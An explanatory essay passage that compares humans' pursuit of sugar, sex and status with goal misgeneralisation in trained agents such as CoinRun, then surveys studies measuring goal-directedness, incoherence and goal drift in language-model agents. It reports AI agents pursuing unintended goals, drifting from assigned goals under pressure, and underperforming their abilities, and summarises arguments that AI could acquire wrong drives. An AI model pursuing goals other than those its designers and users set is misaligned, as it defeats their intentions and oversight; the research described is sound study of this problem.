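One could also argue that the two descriptions are compatible. A chess program finds high-scoring moves just by executing instructions, and people might likewise maximise fitness by acting on a taste for sugar and a fear of predators. But a chess program contains its scoring formula and applies it before every move, so it can still find a high-scoring move in a new position. People seem to have nothing comparable that counts descendants. If so, they should achieve high fitness in conditions like those of their ancestors, but may do badly elsewhere.

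Evidence from traditional societies therefore can't decide the matter, because both sides expect people there to behave in ways that leave many descendants. Industrial societies are a better test. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have themselves tended to assume that people in these societies do not maximise fitness, since fertility is low and many people remain childless. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, some evolutionary demographers nevertheless see low fertility as adaptive, as part of the best balance between the number of children and the investment in each, as long as the economic rewards are large. A few wealthy, well-educated children might eventually leave more descendants than many poor ones. Checking this requires following families for several generations.

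### Four generations of Swedish families

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They took the parents' social position and number of children from hospital and census records, and used national registers to trace the cohort's descendants up to the end of 2009. The parents had an average of 3.2 children, while the cohort members had an average of 1.7.

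Small families brought clear social advantages. Cohort members from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families with seven or more. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations for entering university and 0.21 for family income. The benefit was larger where the parents already had a high social position. It lasted for generations but faded. The number of children in the original family accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in the cohort's education, 1.1 per cent in their children's and 0.3 per cent in their grandchildren's.

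Smaller families did not increase reproductive success in later generations. The cohort's children and grandchildren who came from smaller families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children. If anything, the grandchildren from smaller families had slightly fewer.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they took the number of further children that someone of that age, sex and family size could expect. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, which is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and 0.125 for a great-grandchild, and added up the results. Suppose a woman born in 1920 has four living grandchildren who can each expect 0.5 more children, and two great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.6. If her own children are too old to have more,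 her estimated fitness is

4 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 2 × 1.6 × 0.125 = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

This figure rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, with no flattening among the largest families, and the correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. If small families increased fitness in the long run, the figure should have peaked at a moderate number of children. The number that would have maximised fitness was therefore far above the 1.7 people actually had.

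The study covers one part of one country and contains no genetic data. People who had many children may have differed from the rest in ways the registers do not record. But smaller studies in Europe and the United States had found that low fertility did not help the next generation to reproduce, and the Swedish data rule out small families catching up in the grandchildren's generation. The case against fitness-maximising is strong for modern Sweden, and for any society where nearly all children survive.

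Goodman and colleagues describe the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's proposal that selection gave people a drive for wealth and status because, until recently, both closely predicted whether their children would survive and reproduce. Modern economies give people far more scope to compete for wealth and status, while nearly every child survives. On his account, people still strive for status, and now limit their families to secure it for their children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists a simpler hypothesis, that selection never shaped human minds to optimise family size and that contraception has separated sex from reproduction. Under both hypotheses, people kept pursuing something that used to bring descendants, status in the first and sex in the second, after it had largely stopped doing so.

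### An agent that ran past the coin

The same thing can happen to a program within days. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether trained agents can handle new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps.

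In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin, worth a reward of 10, by the wall at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in the test levels and changed nothing else. The agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging and jumping as competently as before.

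Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, the character might instead fall into the first pit, and an observer couldn't tell which goal it had learned. The researchers consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

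Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment. Across 50,000 test levels, their trained agent collected the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it 55.50 per cent of the time, because many coins lie along the way. The agent's small lead over the script may reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind.

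In a normal level, an agent that runs right looks the same as one that heads for the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to adjust the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and in 950 images from different stages of the levels, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. In the same training run, the critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, while the component that chooses actions had learned to move right.

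"Move right" may be too simple a rule to count as a represented goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner of each new maze. This is better evidence for a goal because the route differs in each maze, but it is still only behavioural evidence.

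Their formal definition relies on behaviour too. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment. The first treats whatever produced the path as an agent pursuing some goal, and the second treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule linking what it observes to what it does. Averaging over many possible goals and many possible rules gives each explanation a probability for the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

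p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

In a small grid world, they applied this to paths that led to where the goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a better explanation, was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so assuming a goal did not improve the explanation. The definition therefore identifies an attributed goal, and usefully requires that the attribution explain the behaviour better than a simpler description does.

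### Varying the coin's position

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably at test, and more variety in its placement helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered the coin over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then found it anywhere in a level. The amount of variety needed evidently depends on the task, because the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large part of the maze during training.

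Varied training cannot help if nobody thinks to vary the feature that matters. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape, though nothing in training had favoured either. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

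The experiment closest to the human case involves keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, and the training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Keys had been a means to the reward, as food is a means to having children, and the agent kept collecting them when more keys no longer helped.

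Langosco and colleagues make this comparison themselves. They expect agents to learn a stand-in that is easier to learn than the rewarded outcome because it has simpler features or the agent encounters it more often. For example, people eat several times a day but have children only a few times in a lifetime, if at all. Citing earlier work by Singh and colleagues, they add that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a stand-in. A taste for rich food may likewise have served human ancestors better than trying to calculate how many descendants they would have.

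### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later made this ambiguity precise, using the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. An agent may have learned exactly how its environment works and still have learned the wrong goal. For example, a mouse in a maze can know every route to the cheese and to the corner, but that knowledge doesn't determine which one it goes to.

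*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a flawed proxy reward but badly on the true one. A proxy is "hackable" if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. If programmers had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the wall, skipping the coin would have been reward hacking. But they rewarded it for getting the coin, and at test it did badly on the same reward it was trained on.

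*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is vulnerable when the situations that tell two goals apart are rare. Suppose that one level in a thousand has its coin in an unusual place, and that an agent which only runs right misses half of those coins. With a reward of 10 per coin, running right costs

10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005

per level on average, or 0.05 per cent of the possible reward. Training that gets close to the highest average reward can easily stop there. The alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned in the same situation, and to judge the agent by its worst case. In levels with a displaced coin, the average regret is 10 × 0.5 = 5, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that this criterion avoids the problem in the setting it studies, and finds that training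 methods based on regret are more robust in experiments as well. They still need a source of levels in which the coin is sometimes out of place.

Language models raise the same problem. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a model trained on helpful and harmless answers that then explains how to hot-wire a car when asked. For most requests, doing what the user asks and doing what a responsible assistant would do lead to the same answer, but here they lead to different ones. The diagnosis is less certain than in CoinRun because a prompt can also assign a goal. Moving the coin doesn't change the agent's training or task, but rewording a request may change both the situation and the objective. A bad answer could therefore come from a disposition left by training or from something the user wrote.

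### Is human evolution evidence about training?

Natural selection favours whatever correlated with reproductive success in the environment where people evolved, and reward favours whatever correlated with it in the environment where the game-playing agent was trained. Both people and the agent can keep pursuing these correlates after the correlation no longer holds.

| | People | CoinRun agent |
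|---|---|---|
| Shaping criterion | Leaving descendants | Reward for taking the coin |
| Original environment | Small bands of foragers | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end |
| Correlate that the agent pursues | Sweet food, sex, perhaps status | Moving right |
| What changed | Cheap sugar, contraception, modern economies | The position of the coin |
| Ability that remains | Finding food, partners and work | Dodging and jumping |
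| What declines | Number of descendants | Reward |

The table shows that the two cases share a structure. It is not evidence that correlates usually diverge from what shaped them, or that the results are usually bad.

People also use evolution as evidence for a stronger claim, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed as a risk in 2019. Training could produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that objective could differ from the one its designers chose. Human brains are the natural example, since selection produced people who plan for things other than having descendants. Langosco and colleagues point out that a goal can misgeneralise without such a search, and their experiments do not demonstrate one. The Sokoban networks described earlier do plan, which makes the possibility more plausible, but they were planning to achieve the goal of the game.

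Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader case in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that natural selection gave people separate desires for hot meals and sharp axes, though it could in principle have given them a single drive to have descendants, with meals and axes only as means. Pursuing meals and axes doggedly helped people have descendants, even though the desires didn't exactly match that criterion. The mismatch mattered little until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire drives in the same way, since drives help with hard tasks, and to end up with the wrong ones.

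The AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target partly supports this, though it looks like an objection. An agent trained by reward need not want reward, which is very close to Tooby and Cosmides's claim about fitness. The disagreement is about what follows. If agents don't generally aim at the thing that shaped them, then people's indifference to fitness doesn't show that something went wrong, because nobody was trying to make people care about fitness. Designers who use reward to train an honest assistant would succeed if the assistant were honest but indifferent to reward. Whether training can instil the trait its designers want is a separate question, which doesn't arise for evolution.

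The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the comparison pairs the wrong processes. Selection acts on genomes, and a genome doesn't contain a person's adult desires. It builds a brain with learning rules and some innate likes and dislikes, and the brain then learns for decades. Training adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, so it is more like learning within one lifetime. Someone who tries chocolate enjoys it and learns to want more. On this view nothing has misgeneralised, because she came to want the thing her brain rewarded her for eating.

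*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) supports this pairing with its account of where rewards come from. Engineers supply the reward function in artificial intelligence, while animals get theirs from evolution, largely through the body's need to keep temperature, energy and similar variables within safe limits. Evolution therefore corresponds to the engineer. A sweet tooth then looks more like a badly chosen reward than a misgeneralised goal, and the remedy would be to choose rewards more carefully.

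Pope's objection works well for chocolate. It is weaker for the kibbutz, where no experience had rewarded people for avoiding their former playmates, and the avoidance came from an inherited cue in a new setting. It does not apply to the CoinRun agent, which had no genome and no separate lifetime of learning. A single process adjusted its weights using a correct reward, and the agent still ran past the coin. The experiment is direct evidence, though on a very small scale, for the claim that the argument from evolution was meant to support.

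Selection and training also differ in how much information each step provides. Selection acts on how many children a person leaves and how well close relatives fare, which becomes clear only over a whole lifetime. That outcome affects all of the person's genes together, whatever each contributed, and depends heavily on luck. Hamidi and Deacon add that selection often only weeds out whatever fails to survive, and that some genes spread by chance. In CoinRun, each update to the weights used 2,048 time steps of play, and the algorithm calculated separately for each weight whether to raise or lower it. A language model learning to predict text gets a loss for every token. Training can therefore fit behaviour to its criterion far more closely than selection can, which is a reason to doubt that trained agents will have mismatches as crude as those in humans.

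But even a lot of information doesn't help if none of it distinguishes between two possible goals. The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm, owned by their company, that generated two hypotheses about the reward. A person then chose between two pictures, which provided one bit of information. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, their agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels. Independent replication would make that figure more convincing, but the original training certainly lacked that bit, and more of the same levels would not have supplied it.

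The most important difference is that developers choose the training data, whereas nobody chose the ancestral environment or could have added a few contraceptives to it to see how people would respond. Langosco and colleagues largely solved the problem by moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels. Developers can also test an agent, find that it has learned the wrong thing and train it again. This control seems to be the best reason to doubt that trained systems will depart from their designers' aims as far as people have departed from fitness, but it applies only to distinctions that developers think of.

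The human case goes further than CoinRun because people changed their own surroundings. They refined sugar and invented the contraceptive pill in pursuit of things they already wanted. In CoinRun, the experimenters moved the coin, and the agent's abilities stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on agents becoming able to change their surroundings as people did, so a game in which the character can only run and jump can't test it.

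Researchers can measure how trained agents behave in unfamiliar conditions. For humans, they have to infer this from history, because they can't rerun evolution with, for example, chocolate available earlier. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict what an agent will pursue in a new environment from how it was trained. The study covers agents trained in more than 100 different ways, many of them with several stages in sequence, and tests each in more than 250 environments outside its training.

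## A language model crossing a grid, and how steadily it pursues an assigned goal

Training alone determined where the CoinRun agent ran, but a user can give a language-model agent a goal in words. Researchers can then check whether the agent pursues that goal. This is hard because an agent that fails to reach the goal may lack the ability or may be aiming at something else.

### Shortest paths

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model to reach a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B partly because it is small by current standards, which made its internals practical to study. At every step the model received the whole map as text, reasoned, and chose up, down, left or right. If it tried to move into a wall, it stayed where it was.

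The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with no loops. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest paths to the goal from the agent's position at each step, and counted how many of the agent's moves followed one.

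Every move took the agent toward its goal on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent did in the densest mazes. Averaged over wall densities, the share was 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. On harder grids, the agent also more often chose different moves from the same square on different runs.

Arghal and colleagues then changed each grid without making it harder. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. A rule such as "move right", which accounts for most of what the CoinRun agent did, would work on some grids and fail on their mirror images. The assumption that the language model is trying to reach the goal square predicts its moves on all of them, so it meets the test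 of forecasting behaviour in new conditions better than a simple rule does.

The agent did much worse when it could not see the whole map. In a version where each square stayed hidden until the agent came within three squares of it, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far more capable model, avoided the walls but still retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Both models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and rarely with earlier ones. Arghal and colleagues left this version out of the main study because they could not tell whether the agents were bad at mazes or bad at pursuing goals.

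### Keys that open nothing

Three more mazes contained a key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, and the agent picked up a key by stepping on its square.

| Maze | What the key did | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Opened the door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | Nothing | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a key on one | Nothing | 71.4% (75.5% without the key) | 67.3% |

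The first maze shows that the agent could pursue an instrumental goal, one that matters only because it helps to reach another. In the second, 97.2 per cent of moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75 per cent led towards the useless key, so the key drew the agent off course in only about two moves out of every hundred. The third maze suggests a mild preference, since an agent indifferent to the key would presumably have taken each path about half the time.

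The game-playing agent that hoarded keys had learned in training that every key could earn a reward. As far as anyone has reported, GPT-OSS-20B had never played these mazes for reward, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, the goal in the prompt mostly but not completely overrode a tendency from training.

Simpler tasks may not produce this distraction. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had two newer models choose among six actions based on one decisive piece of information, and an irrelevant suggestion never changed their choices. But when the decisive information came from a different case, one of the models, gpt-5.4-mini, still acted on it 95.8 per cent of the time, so an agent can respond to the right kind of information without checking that it applies.

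### What the activations contained

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent had an internal state that represented the goal, which its moves alone don't show. They trained probes, small networks that learn to predict a particular fact from a larger network's internal activity. Given that activity and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

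The better probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids, but it identified walls poorly. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activity, classified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly on grids where the better one reached 75.7 per cent. The model therefore encoded a rough map of the grid, including the goal's position, but the simpler probe could recover much less of it.

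The decoded map might explain some of the agent's mistakes, since a move can be wrong on the real grid but right on the map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these matches could be due to chance. On an open floor with the goal diagonally away, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so random moves would match half the time. The match rate was 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls and fell to 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes, where a chance match is less likely. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better overall than the decoded map did (about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent).

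Another probe tested whether the model had planned its moves. Just after the model finished reasoning, the probe identified the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it was right about the next move 41.5 per cent of the time, but it was better at longer sequences. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map also became harder to read after the reasoning. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the whole route and, by the time it has to answer, retain mainly the next step.

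A represented goal has to help cause the behaviour, and the evidence that it does so here is thin. Arghal and colleagues overwrote the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Overwriting a single layer had no effect, even at the positions where the probes had found the map. In the Sokoban network described earlier, changing the encoded route tended to change the route the agent took, which is considerably better evidence. Researchers know that GPT-OSS-20B contains information about the goal, but not how it uses that information.

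### Two formulas for goal-directedness

Dennett's intentional stance attributes a goal when doing so helps to predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They posit a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and ask how much better it predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

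π is the agent's actual policy, s is what it observes, d is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over what the agent actually does. The policies π′ model an agent pursuing the posited goal with varying skill. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and skill. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, hence the name maximum-entropy goal-directedness. If the agent makes several decisions, the formula sums their contributions.

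Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then a policy that also does so 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average log probability of

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that goes either way at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well.

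The score of 0.19 does not reveal why the mouse went the wrong way a fifth of the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want a measure that separates ability from the use an agent makes of it:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average performance, R₀ is what random actions would achieve, and R* is the best the agent could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. For the same mouse, if performance is the chance of getting the cheese, R is 0.8 and R₀ is 0.5. If the mouse has a perfect nose, R* is 1 and its score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If it has a cold and can identify the right end only 80 per cent of the time, R* is 0.8 and its score is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, because it is doing all it can. The first measure is 0.19 in both cases, because the mouse behaves identically.

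R* is difficult to find, so Everitt and colleagues used simulated building blocks and broke each task into parts they could test separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a random error of about 10 per cent. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine measurements is off by about 0.3 cm, so measuring repeatedly helps. They first had each model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as accurately in the full task.

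Most of the eight models, released between 2023 and early 2025, performed below their own abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. In a block-stacking task with interference from random errors and Wikipedia passages, both scored very high even though neither did the task perfectly.

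The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the formula measures something about the model, not only the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could reflect other aims the model learned in training. Developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims rather than neglecting the tower.

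### Is there anything to measure?

The philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard think that no such number can be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), they first consider a mouse searching for cheese when there is none. No route is better than any other, so the mouse is indistinguishable from one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives both mice a score of 0, as it does whenever an agent's actions cannot affect the posited outcome. It would also give 0 to a salmon whose home stream has dried up. This is a defect if the number is supposed to show whether an animal has a goal. It matters less if one follows MacDermott and colleagues' recommendation and reads the number as the amount of evidence that a particular setting provides.

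Rajcic and Søgaard also ask exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might settle for cheese tomorrow. A description of its goal could always include more detail, but experimenters can test the details that matter to them. Moving the coin distinguished "reach the coin" from "move right", and removing the door distinguished "get the key" from "reach the goal". MacDermott and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can fail to distinguish a means from an end. If an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome.

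If a second mouse also wants the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival turn away has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or cannot smell the cheese well. The standard formulas treat everything outside the agent as part of the environment, and methods that drop this assumption quickly require too much computation to be practical. This seems to be the most serious objection for groups of interacting agents.

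Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside an agent does not settle what its goal is either, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be looking for something yellow without any notion of cheese. To show that internal means can differ, they trained up to 1,000 very simple networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This result shows little about probes like those in the grid study, which use one network's activity while it runs and are trained on examples from that same network.

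They are right that any score depends on which goals and outcomes an observer chooses to consider, but it also depends on the agent. Two researchers who agree on the grid and the candidate goal will get the same score, which may be low whatever they expected. Where scores can't identify what an agent is doing, internal evidence could in principle show that it was searching for an absent goal, or heading for a square where it wrongly believed the goal to be. The grid study began to investigate the second case.

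### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent that misses its target in the same way every time may be pursuing something else. If it misses in a different way each time, it is probably not pursuing any other goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. An agent that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. An agent that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the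 first agent and 1 for the second.

They asked a model each question at least 30 times, using science and general-knowledge tests, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, was more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. This isn't only because harder questions take longer. Among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were also more incoherent than those with less, with little difference in accuracy.

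Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

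Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. Averaging several attempts helped more, since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, but an agent cannot average over attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data give this only limited support. A model that half remembers a chemistry answer, like a person who does, may guess differently each time while still consistently trying to answer correctly. Incoherence is also measured as the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model's answers vary less, if bias falls faster. Most of the tests had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues saw no serious mismatch in them between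 what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. An agent that has learned the wrong goal can make very consistent errors, as the one in CoinRun did.

### Drift over long runs

An agent answering a question with four possible answers has little time to drift from its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a longer task, managing a simulated investment fund quarter by quarter. The assigned goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. The agent then received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more profitable rivals, none of which included an instruction to change its goal.

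Drift is the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks without pressure, minus the share invested in them under pressure. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the emissions goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the goal was profit and the pressure was to cut emissions, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, removed nearly all of the drift.

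Agents found it harder to return to a goal after a detour. In another version, they had to pursue profit first, to build up the fund, and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although under the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold. Agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at not buying them.

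Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, agents drifted more the more of these replies there were. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier replies, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. This looks like habit, but the model's weights don't change, and clearing the text would remove the pattern. The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the original goal during the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet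 drifted more when it continued from one that GPT-4o mini had written. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They noted in 2025 that agents could solve engineering and research problems that take human experts an hour, writing millions of tokens along the way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress by estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon, has grown steeply from one generation of models to the next.

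An agent that finishes a long job must have kept to its goal reasonably well, or recovered when it strayed. But the horizon measures performance, which is R in Everitt and colleagues' formula, so we can't tell from it whether failures came from lack of skill or from drift. An agent with a long horizon might also abandon its goal when someone pushes it towards another.

### How steady are people?

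People, a tempting standard of comparison for a language model, are not very steady in their goals or preferences. Most have abandoned a New Year's resolution. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still put a higher price on the second bet, a pattern that became known as preference reversal.

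Neither fact is directly comparable to the figures for language models. Preference reversals tend to go in the same direction, so repeated trials would show a consistent pattern rather than the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measure. A choice between gambles also has no correct answer from which to calculate bias. Someone who resolves to learn Spanish and gives up in February may have sensibly decided that it wasn't worth the time, whereas in the trading simulation the prompt fixes the goal and any departure from it counts as drift.

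Psychologists have more comparable tests of persistence. In one that Everitt and colleagues mention, people try to form words from sets of letters, some of which make no word, and the experimenter times how long they keep trying. In their equivalent for language models, a tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild largely matched their other scores. Everitt and colleagues also counted how often a model measured a block before answering, but this count can overstate persistence because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same request. They compared models only with one another on these tasks, so the results cannot show whether people would do better.

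The only human data in Hägele and colleagues' study come from a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second. These rankings are evidence about reputations, and people may notice more contradictions in clever people because they are more interesting to watch.

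Experimenters could probably compare drift in people and language models fairly by giving human volunteers the same simulated fund, instructions and emails, and scoring their trades with the same formula. Incoherence is harder to compare, because a language model can answer a question 30 times with no memory of its earlier answers, while a person remembers the first answer when giving the second. Asking 30 different people once each would avoid that problem, but the scatter in their answers would then include differences between people.

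## The coffee-fetching robot, and whether self-preservation needs evolution

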